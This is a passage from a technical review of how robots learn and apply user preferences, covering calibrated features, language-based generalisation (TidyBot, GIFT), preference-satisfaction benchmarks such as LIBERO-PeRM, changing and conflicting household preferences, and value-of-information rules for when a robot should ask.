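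To teach a calibrated feature, a person answers contextual feature queries. In each query, the person sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single named feature, or that they are equal. For distance from the laptop, a person would choose an empty mug over a full one held dangerously close to the keyboard. For distance from the stove, two situations with the stove off are equal wherever the arm is. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model with $\phi'_i$ in place of the reward, and an answer of "equal" pushes the two values together. "Equal" answers are especially useful because they show when a feature stops mattering. The person then compares situations by overall preference, and the robot uses those answers to set the weights.

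The simulated arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness, always near a stove of varying heat. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared their method with networks that had to learn the effects of context from general preference queries about 1, 10, 25 or 50 different sets of preference weights. They then taught each system ten new sets. After five preference queries for each new set, their method, which uses calibrated features, identified the better of two situations 75–86% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 65–75% for the best alternative. The largest gap was 14.9 percentage points. When context affected all three features in a setting, the gap shrank to between 4 and 9 points.

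Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed ten times fewer preference queries to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the earlier training, in which every system received 100 queries, or 300 when all three features depended on context. With 100 training queries, a method that needs five preference queries instead of 50 would use 105 in total instead of 150, a much smaller reduction. But the features are reusable, so for ten different sets of weights the totals would be 150 and 600. The tests with one context-dependent feature also favored the method, because it used all 100 training queries on the feature that the researchers knew depended on context. The simulated people also had exactly the kind of reward function that the method assumes.

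The learned features were weakest in the cases that began this section. When heat and fullness could take any value, the networks failed to learn that distance stops mattering if the stove is off or the cup is empty. The queries used randomly chosen situations, in which the heat is almost never exactly zero. Deliberately including many queries with cold stoves and empty cups might fix this.

Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught two features of their own: how the stove's heat should affect the arm's distance from it, and how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. They answered 100 queries about each, which should take eight to ten minutes according to the instructions. On a scale from 4 to 28, they rated the match with their own preference at 12.3 for the ordinary feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Fifty answers, or about five minutes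 of teaching, therefore worked nearly as well as 100. However, they judged the features from coloured maps on a screen and never watched a robot act on them.

People also disagreed about the effect of context. Seven of the 12 gave some version of "the hotter the stove, the further away", and the other five each wanted something different. One wanted the arm at least half a countertop away if the stove was on at all, and another made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula. One participant didn't want the arm directly above the stove even when the stove was off.

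Distance from the stove still mattered to that last participant when the stove was cold, so a calibrated feature must contain some of the person's preference as well as facts about heat. Choices alone can't show what belongs in the feature and what belongs in its weight, because doubling the weight when the stove heats up gives the same score as doubling the feature. Separating the two is useful if a feature that someone taught when she had time still predicts what she wants when her priorities change, for example when she is in a hurry. The simulations had this property by design, and nobody tested it with the 12 participants.

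### New objects: a rule in words

Neither approach helps with the notebook if the robot has features only for the laptop and the stove. A rule in words, such as "keep liquids away from things that water can damage", can cover objects the robot has never encountered.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of generalising preferences for a robot that tidies rooms. The user types a few examples of where things go, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a black shirt and a dark purple one in the closet. A language model summarises these as "light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet", and uses the summary to decide where to put black socks or a beige shirt. The same method can learn how to handle things, for example that the robot should place shirts carefully but may toss socks.

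In a test with 96 written scenarios, a language model had to choose where to put 672 new objects. It chose the right place for 91.2% of them when it first summarized the user's examples, compared with 78.5% when it answered directly from the same examples. Putting each new object with the known object whose name was most similar, according to a network trained on images and text, was right 83.7% of the time. Using common sense without any examples, the model got 45.6% right, which shows how much the scenarios depended on personal habits. Summaries written by people raised the figure to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's summaries and not from applying them.

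Forty people also compared the placements based on summaries with those from the similarity method. They preferred the summary-based placements 47% of the time and the similarity-based ones 19% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. They judged the placements against written examples supplied by someone else, so the result is evidence that the rules made sense to people, but it doesn't show that anyone's own home ended up as they wanted it.

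On a real robot, the system put away 85% of 240 objects. The overhead camera located 92.5% of them, the robot recognised the category of 95.5% of those, and its movements succeeded 96.2% of the time. These three rates multiply to the overall 85%, and the language model chose the right place every time. The rules also made recognition easier because the robot only had to tell apart a few broad categories, which it did correctly for 95.5% of the images, compared with 70.7% when it picked from the names of the objects in the scene.

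Later systems use more information about what is already in the room. PARSEC, from *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), learns from demonstrations and a partly arranged scene. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that earlier methods usually assume that objects already in the scene are in the right place, which is unlikely in a real home. Its method allows for misplaced objects, leaves irrelevant objects where they are, and uses a language model only when uncertain.

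### New objects in an old role

GIFT, a method from March 2026, applies the same idea to a learned reward function. Suppose a person teaches a robot to pack a bag for an art class by demonstrating with a paintbrush. The robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, which has no sensible value for modelling clay. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the reward function as it is and change how the robot describes the new scene to it:

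1. A language model receives the person's demonstrations and, for the same scenes, paths that the person did not choose, such as those of a planner that always takes the shortest route. It infers the intent that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
2. It turns the intent into a question that groups the objects, such as "Is this an art supply?"
3. It matches each new object with a training object that plays the same role, or marks it as a distractor.
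4. The robot scores possible paths with the old reward function, as if each new object were its match.

The last step is

$$\tilde r(\tau' \mid \omega) = r\big(f_\omega(\tau')\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the inferred intent, $\tau'$ is a path in the new scene and $f_\omega$ replaces the objects with their matches. The positions and the robot's movements stay the same.

Suppose the old reward function gives 4 points for putting the paintbrush in the bag and none for a distractor. The new scene contains a toothbrush and some modelling clay. A method that compares words matches the toothbrush with the paintbrush, so packing the toothbrush earns 4 points and packing the clay earns none. A method that compares pictures can make a similar mistake with a broomstick or a dish scrubber. Given the intent "pack art supplies", GIFT matches the clay with the paintbrush and marks the toothbrush as a distractor,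 so the clay earns 4 points and the toothbrush earns none. If the intent were "set aside painting supplies", the clay would be a distractor too.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated arm: carrying a mug without bringing liquid near things that water damages, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack with either art supplies or reading material, and putting either valuables or electronics in a drawer. The abstract mentions more than 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiments gives this as the total before the researchers split them into training and test objects.

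The researchers measured how often each method identified the path the simulated person would prefer. GIFT beat the best of three other methods by about 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by about 7% on the other two. One of these methods compared pictures, one compared words, and one used the same language model without an inferred intent. On deliberately confusing objects, the language model without an intent often classed relevant objects as irrelevant. The picture and word methods made many errors even when the researchers used the test answers to pick the best possible threshold. With demonstrations on a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone over the confusing options.

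Amin and colleagues also give a bound on how far the substitution can distort the score:

$$\big|\tilde r(\tau' \mid \omega) - r(\tau')\big| \;\le\; L \sum_t \big(1 - K_t\big)$$

$K_t$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the similarity under the inferred intent between the situation at step $t$ and its match. $L$ limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. With $L = 2$, 60 steps and a similarity of 0.95 throughout, the score can be off by at most 6.

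This bound offers less protection than it appears to. GIFT makes only yes-or-no decisions, so $K_t$ is 1 for every match. If the language model wrongly matches a toothbrush with a paintbrush, the formula still gives a maximum error of zero, because it assumes that matched situations deserve the same reward. The bound also measures distance from the reward the old function would have given the new scene. GIFT makes the substitution because that function scores unfamiliar objects unreliably, so a reward close to the old score may still be far from what the person wants.

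A yes-or-no match also carries over the full strength of a preference. Once the notebook has the laptop's role, the arm will take as long a detour for a cheap notebook as for an expensive laptop. GIFT could be combined with calibrated features, so that GIFT determines the role an object plays and the calibrated feature adjusts how much it matters.

### How general should the preference be?

Every method that puts a preference into words must state it at some level of generality. If the owner packs a paintbrush before her painting class, she could have any of the three intents in this table.

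| New item | "Paintbrushes" | "Art supplies" | "Things for today's class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another paintbrush | Pack | Pack | Pack |
| Modelling clay | Leave | Pack | Leave |
| Apron | Leave | Leave | Pack |

TidyBot and GIFT can both choose the wrong level of abstraction. TidyBot's most common failure was a summary that just listed the examples, which doesn't help with new objects. An older language model, which did this more often, placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of new ones. TidyBot also generalized too far, merging a top drawer and a bottom drawer into "drawers". Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary the level of abstraction unpredictably and that GIFT doesn't yet hold back when uncertain. The prompt's wording also matters. GIFT's instructions ask for categories instead of particular objects, so an owner who wants only her favourite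 brush packed will probably get a bag of art supplies.

The description of GIFT gives the intent behind the coffee task as avoiding "water-sensitive objects" in one place and "water-sensitive electronics" in another. This one-word difference determines whether the intent covers the paper notebook, which is water-sensitive but not electronic.

More varied demonstrations help a robot choose between these readings. Suppose the owner packs one item on each of three days, and a quarter of her art supplies are paintbrushes. If she wanted any art supply and picked at random, all three items would be paintbrushes only 1.6% of the time, so three paintbrushes are fairly strong evidence for the narrow reading, that she wants only paintbrushes. Packing a single piece of clay would rule that reading out. But if paintbrushes were the only art supplies within reach, packing three of them would not show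 whether she also wanted clay.

The things she leaves behind are as informative as the things she packs, provided that she could have packed them. GIFT's comparison with a default planner doesn't supply this evidence, because the planner's path shows what the robot would have done, not what the owner considered and rejected. TidyBot's examples do supply it, because they cover every place where things can go. If shirts go on the sofa and other clothes go in the closet, the closet examples show that "clothes on the sofa" is too broad. About a third of the 96 scenarios separated a narrow category from a wider one in this way, and TidyBot placed 90.1% of the new objects in those scenarios correctly.

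To recognise "things for today's class", the robot also has to see the owner pack on different days and have a timetable showing the subject of each class. Without the timetable, if she takes clay to a sculpture class next week, the robot will either broaden the rule to art supplies or infer that her preference has changed.

How a preference carries over to a new setting also depends on the user's reasons for it. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind the way people arrange their homes: practicality, habit, keeping related things together and common sense. These can support the same arrangement in one kitchen and different arrangements in the next. If a user keeps her mugs beside the coffee machine because that is practical, they should move when the machine does, but if she is just used to having them on that shelf, they should stay there.

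No experiment here directly tests the choice of level of generality. GIFT's alternatives, such as art supplies and reading material, are separate categories, and neither contains the other. A better test would assign several people the same first demonstration but different intentions, from narrow to broad, and then use new objects for which those intentions call for different actions. It would count rules that were too broad separately from rules that were too narrow, since an average could hide that a method always generalises by one step. Similar comparisons would be useful for vision-language-action models, which may never put the preference into words.

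Until such evidence exists, the robot can reasonably decide how broadly to interpret a preference by the harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary detour around a notebook takes a few seconds, but skipping a necessary one could ruin the notebook, so the robot should interpret a concern about spills broadly. With a bag that has room for only a few things, a broad rule could crowd out something the owner needs, so it may be worth asking her which kinds of items she means.

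## Preference satisfaction: doing the task the way the user wants

If the arm carries the coffee over the laptop and sets it down without a spill, a test that records only task success counts the attempt as perfect. Preference satisfaction measures how far successful attempts also respect what the user wanted. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, score the two separately on simulated tasks built from the LIBERO scenes. Over $N$ attempts, they calculate

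$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n, \qquad SA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n\, d_n$$

$SR$ is the task success rate and $SA$ is preference satisfaction. $G_n$ is 1 if attempt $n$ reached the task goal and 0 if it didn't. The label $d_n$ is a rating of how well the attempt respected the preference and can be 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1.

Suppose the arm delivers the coffee in eight of ten attempts. In two of the eight it stays well clear of the laptop (label 1), in two it comes slightly too close (3/4), and in four it passes almost over the laptop (1/4). Task success is 80%, but satisfaction is (2 + 1.5 + 1)/10, or 45%. A failed attempt adds nothing to either score, so low satisfaction can mean that the robot fails the task or completes it in the wrong way. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average label of the completed attempts, here 56%, which helps distinguish the two problems.

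### Paired demonstrations

LIBERO-PeRM contains 37 preferences of three kinds. The eight motion preferences concern the robot's path or speed, such as "keep away from the stove" or "slow down". The 14 skill preferences concern how the robot performs a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it. The 15 user-profile preferences are facts about the user that affect which object or place the robot should choose, such as that the user likes red objects or keeps food in the upper drawer.

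Li and colleagues generate demonstrations of the same task with and without each preference:

1. They choose a preference and a LIBERO scene. A vision-language model picks the object or area that the preference concerns. For a user profile, it may also add an object, such as a red bowl beside the existing one, so that the robot has a choice.
2. The model writes one plan that follows the preference and one that ignores it.
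3. Software carries out both plans with a library of movements. Each movement began as one human demonstration, which a motion planner turned into many variations.
4. The system builds a scoring rule. It measures speed and distance from the trajectory, checks images for details such as where the gripper held the mug, and records which objects the robot used.

The collection has 312 tasks and about 40,800 demonstrations. Human reviewers inspected samples of the demonstrations and their labels and initially disagreed on 11.8% of them.

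### Before and after preference training

The table gives results for π0.5, the best of six vision-language-action models that Li and colleagues tested without preference training. Every instruction stated the preference in words. The last column is satisfaction divided by success.

| Test of π0.5 | Task success | Preference satisfaction | Average label when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 25% |
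| Untrained, skill | 100% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Untrained, user profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, all kinds, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned, all kinds, unseen layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% | 76% |

The untrained model almost always completed the motion and skill tasks but mostly ignored the preference. A satisfaction score of 24.4% doesn't mean that it followed the preference a quarter of the time. Both scores are exactly a quarter of the matching success rate, probably because every completed attempt earned the label 1/4. (The published average for all three kinds, 37.9%, is higher than each of the separate scores, so it can't be their average.)

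Results for user profiles were different because a profile can change which object the robot has to handle. All six untrained models had identical success and satisfaction scores on these tasks, so the success test apparently required the preferred object. The benchmark therefore separates the goal from the preference less cleanly for user profiles than for motion and skill.

Fine-tuning made it possible to learn the preferences, but satisfaction fell by 54 points in unseen layouts, even with the same tasks and preferences. About 46 of those points were lost because more attempts failed the task, and the other eight because completed attempts followed the preference less closely. This split comes from holding the average label for completed attempts at 97%, which would have put satisfaction in unseen layouts at 36.4%.

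When Li and colleagues trained the model on ordinary LIBERO tasks first and preferences second, it succeeded on only 52.3% of tasks without a preference. Mixing the two kinds of data raised this to 91.0%. The mixture also helped when the instruction only hinted at the preference, for example by mentioning that the mug had just come out of the microwave instead of asking the robot to hold the handle. The model satisfied 70.1% of these hinted preferences, compared with 42.6% after training on preferences alone. However, satisfaction of motion preferences fell from 85.4% to 66.1%.

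### Why varied layouts and plain examples help

With the total held at about 2,250 demonstrations, training on five layouts worked better than training on two or three with more demonstrations of each. When the stove appears in several places, as with the sinks in varied homes, one memorised path no longer fits all the recordings.

Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without the preference also helped, even with only three layouts. Li and colleagues think this is likely because the added demonstrations make the policy rely on the instruction, though they didn't test this directly. If every recording in one kitchen shows the detour, the policy can predict the detour from the image of the kitchen and ignore the words "keep away from the stove". Once other recordings show a direct path in the same kitchen, only the words distinguish the two cases. Someone teaching the coffee task could apply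 the same idea by moving the laptop between demonstrations and including a few direct paths, labelled as ones where the distance doesn't matter.

Neither remedy solved the hardest case, in which both the layout and the task were new. Even with more data, performance stayed far below the level in familiar settings.

### Two preferences at once

People often want a robot to follow two preferences at once, such as moving slowly and staying low. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on two preferences separately, then tested it on both together. It completed the task and satisfied both preferences in 25% of attempts, compared with 58.3% under the conditions it had trained on.

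Isolating one preference from a pair was even harder. The model learned one preference alone and the same preference combined with a second, and was then asked for the second alone. It completed 37.5% of the tasks and had a satisfaction score of zero. In the coffee example, this would be like a robot that had learned "slow" and "slow and low" but could not produce "low". The model may have learned the pair as a single style, just as one push on the arm can change both distance and tilt.

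Contradictory instructions made the robot less reliable. When an instruction contained two incompatible preferences, task success fell from 73% to 66% and satisfaction from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the satisfaction score counted only the preference the robot satisfied better. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. A person might choose the task or point out the contradiction, but the tests give no credit for noticing a conflict.

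All these results come from simulation, with preferences that someone has already put into words and that software can measure. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover preferences that a user shows without stating, or feels but can't describe. Fifteen people rated the benchmark's preferences as plausible for a home, at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but none of them lived with a robot or taught it anything.

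### Keeping control of a preference on a new task

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can destroy its ability to follow preferences it has already learned. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on requests such as "grasp low" and "grasp high". On a new task, the policy grasped at the requested height 88% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations that showed both styles but did not name them, it did so 50% of the time, which is what a robot would score by ignoring the request.

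Hong and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to recognise a style as well as perform it. A frozen copy of the recogniser labels the new demonstrations, and the policy trains on the labelled demonstrations. The resulting policy used the requested grasp height 90% of the time. On a real arm, they transferred a choice of path from carrying objects to pushing a bowl, and a choice of direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary fine-tuning, and task success was similar.

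The method also followed two preferences together in 93.8% of simulated attempts. This doesn't contradict the 25% in LIBERO-PeRM, because Hong and colleagues trained on all four combinations. When the new task is small, an owner who can spare a few minutes to label demonstrations by hand may not need the recogniser. With only ten hand-labelled demonstrations, the policy followed the grasp-height preference 86% of the time.

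### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A user may want a movement that the robot has never produced. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, had π0.5 attempt a task repeatedly and selected the attempts that came closest to a preference, such as carrying an object higher. They trained the model to imitate both the selected attempts and the successful attempts in general, then exaggerated the difference between the two:

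$$p_w(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory among the general attempts, $p^+(\tau)$ is its probability among the selected ones, and $w$ sets how strong the exaggeration is. Suppose high paths make up 20% of the general attempts and 40% of the selected ones. With $w = 1$, the robot takes a high path 40% of the time. With $w = 5$, the value Rho and colleagues used, it takes one 97% of the time. The network can also extrapolate a little beyond the paths it has seen, and each new round of attempts starts from the higher paths.

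In a test where a real robot arm put a cube on a plate, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. The success rate stayed above 90% for most rounds. The robot first needed 100 ordinary demonstrations because π0.5 could not do the task at all on that arm.

Stronger steering toward a preference made the robot less reliable. In simulation, the strongest steering lowered π0.5's task success by 20 to 30 percentage points. Success fell less when the policy's starting behaviour was more varied. A policy trained on carrying heights from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres reached about 24 centimetres with more than 85% success, while one trained on heights from 14 to 16 centimetres reached only about 20 centimetres, with roughly 50% success. A formula ranked the simulated attempts by height or speed, so these results show how much steering can change the behaviour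 but not whether a person would like it.

A single ranking also doesn't show why someone preferred one attempt to another. When a robot moved toast to a plate, for example, one attempt could be unhygienic because the gripper touched the toast, while another used the spatula but dropped the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people named the qualities they were comparing, such as speed, care or hygiene, and chose the better attempt on each. For the toast task, they made 1,477 comparisons on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 labels. A reward model learns to score each quality, and the policy takes the desired scores as input, so a user can later ask for more care or more speed without retraining.

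Across four tasks on a real arm, this improved performance by an average of 38 percentage points over the next-best method. In simulation, the policy also learned to place a nut quickly on the right peg, although the demonstrations showed only quick placement on the left and slow placement on the right. Li and colleagues found combining qualities much harder, but they trained only on demonstrations, whereas Torne and colleagues' method can also learn from the robot's own scored attempts. The policy still accepts only the qualities chosen for its training, so if the owner starts to care about noise, someone has to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

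### Steering at run time

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a model for every new preference is impractical once the robot is in use. One alternative is to leave the model unchanged and store preferences outside it. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written profile of each user, which a planner consults before it sends instructions to a frozen vision-language-action model. A real robot asked only to "serve me food" used the profile to select a carrot for a vegetarian.

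Giving the robot a preference in words works well for choosing what to serve but less well for controlling how the arm moves. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) notes that a model may ignore the words it receives or lack the skill they call for. In LIBERO-PeRM, for example, the untrained π0.5 received each motion preference in words, but its behavior changed little. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) bypasses language by feeding a user's simple control inputs directly into the model's predicted actions. This lets the user guide the arm without taking over completely, but the user has to be present.

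The tests use different tasks and scores, so their percentages can't be compared directly. For the coffee drinker, the most practical option is probably a model that its developer has already trained to respond to common requests about speed, height and distance, with a stored profile that supplies her usual choices. Learning from repeated attempts makes more sense for a movement she wants every day and can't get by asking.

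### When preferences change

Suppose the arm takes the wide route around the laptop on Monday and Tuesday, and on Wednesday the owner asks for the direct one. She may be in a hurry, or she may have stopped worrying about the laptop. *AdaHome* (2026), which tests a smart-home assistant, distinguishes a temporary deviation (choices A, A, B, A) from a lasting shift (A, A, B, B). The first three choices are the same in both, so no method can distinguish them using only the choices made through Wednesday.

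A user's words may show whether a preference is lasting or temporary. Wang and colleagues instruct their planner to store lasting preferences in the user's profile and to keep temporary requests within the current conversation. If the user withdraws a preference, the system deletes it. When the robot can learn only from behaviour, it could give more weight to recent days. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) do this in *PARAssist*, where a robot learns which tasks a person wants help with by comparing the tasks they do themselves with the ones they hand over. The robot retrains on a fixed number of recent days, so it can adapt if the person's physical condition changes.

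A fixed window also discards old habits that may return. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated households in which one resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. The robot had to find objects that moved to other rooms during the illness. On the first day of the first illness, the rate at which a language model with the full history of sightings chose the right room on its first try fell by 47 percentage points. On the first day of the second illness, it fell by only 25 points. For a model that kept only written summaries, the drops were 51 and 48 points.

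The summaries recorded where things had gone but not why. A week after the first recovery, the researchers found 426 notes that listed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone was ill. The comparison of the two illnesses covers only three simulated households, and it concerns where people leave things, not how they want a robot to move. Still, it supports keeping the original record of what a user chose and when, even after the robot adopts a new preference. The robot should apply an explicit correction at once, but it can do so without erasing that record.

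Few studies follow real users over time. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a navigation robot in repeated sessions and often revised their first opinions as they gained experience. A preference that the coffee drinker teaches on her first evening may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the arm. *COOPERA* (2025) studies assistance over long periods, but with simulated people. None of these studies follows real users of a vision-language-action model for months to see whether the model adapts as their preferences change.

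### When members of a household disagree

The coffee drinker wants a wide route around her laptop, but her partner works at the other end of the table and doesn't want the arm sweeping past. Separate profiles don't resolve this conflict. CarryOn applies the profile of whoever makes the request, which is reasonable for a meal that only one person eats, but the route affects both people. *COMMET* (2025) covers cases in which another person gives the robot a command or occupies the space it needs. It predicts the right response from one user's past choices, so the other person's wishes count only as far as that user takes them into account.

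Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, represent each person's reasons explicitly. Every option and every argument has a starting score $\tau$ between 0 and 1. If $E$ is the total strength of the arguments that support it minus the total strength of those that attack it, its final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

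Suppose both routes start with a score of 0.5. The owner's argument that coffee could ruin the laptop has a strength of 0.6 and supports the wide route, raising it to 0.63. Her partner's argument about the arm getting in the way has a strength of 0.4 and supports the direct route, raising it to 0.57, so the robot takes the wide route. If the robot then sees that the cup is empty, that fact can attack the owner's argument. With a strength of 0.8, it reduces her argument to 0.37 and the wide route to 0.56, so the robot switches to the direct route.

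Anyone in the household can see which argument changed the result, and the robot needs no retraining. But the result depends on the starting scores, and the couple may disagree about those as much as about the route. If her partner's argument had started at 0.7, the direct route would have won from the beginning. Civit and colleagues examine how such scores affect the outcome in an example where a caregiver and an older person disagree about repeating a physical test. They don't test whether people in a real dispute would accept the robot's decision.

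A new benchmark, *RobotValues* (2026), covers the choice of what to do in household decisions where people's values conflict, and lists everyone with a real stake in each decision. For a robot arm's movements, the closest evidence is LIBERO-PeRM's test with two incompatible preferences, where the robot became worse at the task and at satisfying either preference. Until models handle such instructions better, the system should choose one route before it instructs the arm, because a model given both people's wishes could follow neither route and also fail to bring the coffee.

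## When the robot should ask

The robot could ask the person before choosing between a wide route and a direct one. Answering takes only a few seconds but interrupts whatever the person is doing, and if the robot asked about every cup, it would be easier for the person to carry the cups by hand.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a mistake

The robot should ask when the expected loss from acting on a wrong guess is greater than the cost of interrupting the person. If her answer would settle the matter, the rule is

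$$p_{\text{wrong}} \times L > C$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, and $C$ is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose the owner tells the robot to clear a table after a party, and each interruption costs her the equivalent of 50 cents. The robot finds a half-full paper cup and is 80% sure that she has finished with it. Throwing away a drink she still wanted would cost her about $1, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $1, or 20 cents, and the robot should clear the cup away without asking. It also finds a ring, which it is 99.9% sure is a plastic toy but which could be a diamond ring worth $3,000. The expected loss from throwing the ring away is 0.001 × $3,000, or $3, so the robot should ask. Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss is more than 50 cents, which requires a chance of a mistake above 50% for the cup but only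 about 0.02% for the ring.

Often the robot can avoid both the mistake and the question. If it leaves the ring on the table, the owner loses nothing but a little tidiness, worth perhaps 20 cents. The general rule therefore compares asking with the best action available:

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(a,\theta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid y}\big[L(a,\theta)\big]\Big] \;>\; C$$

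Here $\theta$ is what the person wants, $y$ is her answer and $L(a,\theta)$ is the loss from action $a$. The left side is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the average expected loss of the best action after her answer. This difference is the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966. If leaving the ring alone costs 20 cents, an answer can't save more than 20 cents, so the robot should leave it there without asking.

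*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question is also worthless if the answer would not change what the robot does. In the room with the lamp, the detour around the laptop was worthwhile only if the owner would accept more than 3.33 metres of extra path for each extra metre of distance, so finding out whether she would accept 2 or 3 would not change the route.

Some methods ask whenever the robot is uncertain enough, however bad a mistake would be. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, where $p(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and has the robot ask when the entropy exceeds an interruption cost multiplied by the logarithm of the number of goals. Dividing the entropy by that logarithm gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which the cup scores 0.72 and the ring 0.01. With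 an interruption cost between those values, the robot would ask about the cup and throw the ring away. Entropy is a reasonable guide only when all mistakes are about equally bad.

The person may also correct the robot without being asked. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. If corrections take little effort, acting can reveal as much as asking, and the person doesn't have to do anything when the robot guesses right. Their method uses a language model to list the person's possible intentions, simulate the person's answers and corrections, and estimate the value of asking and of acting. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also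 did slightly better than a version that always asked. A correction only helps if the person notices the mistake in time to undo it. This is likely if the robot puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, but unlikely if it throws a ring in the rubbish.

### Imperfect answers and unreliable confidence

People's answers can be wrong, and so can the robot's estimate of its own accuracy. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that had just failed at a task and could either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected costs are

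$$\text{act: } 11 - 10p \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5p$$

Asking and acting have the same expected penalty at $p \approx 0.59$, so a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 for asking, 7.0 for acting), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (4.8 for asking, 3.0 for acting). If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, the threshold rises to 82%. If it is 10, asking is never worthwhile.

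When Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six open vision-language models, a fourfold change in the penalty for asking had no effect on how often the models asked. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether their diagnoses were correct. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, the model chose "cannot be determined" 78–100% of the time when it was last in the list of options, but only 0–6% of the time when it was first. These models had only 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. For now, it is safer to calculate $p$ from the robot's past results than to ask the model how sure it is.

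### What each kind of question reveals

The robot could ask the owner to compare two paths, give another demonstration or name what matters. A comparison is easy to answer but provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration provides a whole path, including its flaws. The owner can name the laptop in one word, but neither that nor an instruction to stay away from it specifies how long a detour is worth taking.

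DemPref, which the Stanford AI Lab presented in 2019, uses demonstrations for a rough idea of the reward function and comparisons to refine it:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot uses the noisily rational model to estimate how likely each possible reward function is.
2. The robot generates two new paths, chosen so that the person's answer will rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.
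3. The person ranks the two paths and her own demonstration from best to worst.
4. If she prefers one of the new paths, it replaces her demonstration in the next question.

Keeping the demonstration in the question guarantees at least one sensible option. Without it, the robot sometimes offered two paths so poor that people couldn't meaningfully choose between them. A full ranking of three paths can also provide up to 2.6 bits of information, because there are six possible orders.

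Fifteen people taught a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, using both DemPref and inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone. They steered the arm with a joystick, and even an experienced user produced jerky movements that stopped short of the target. The robots then did the task in a slightly different setting. One robot that had learned only from demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never tried to reach the target. Participants overwhelmingly rated the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred to teach with DemPref, but they did not find it easier to use, largely because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 15 minutes for twenty questions.

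### Indifference or inattention

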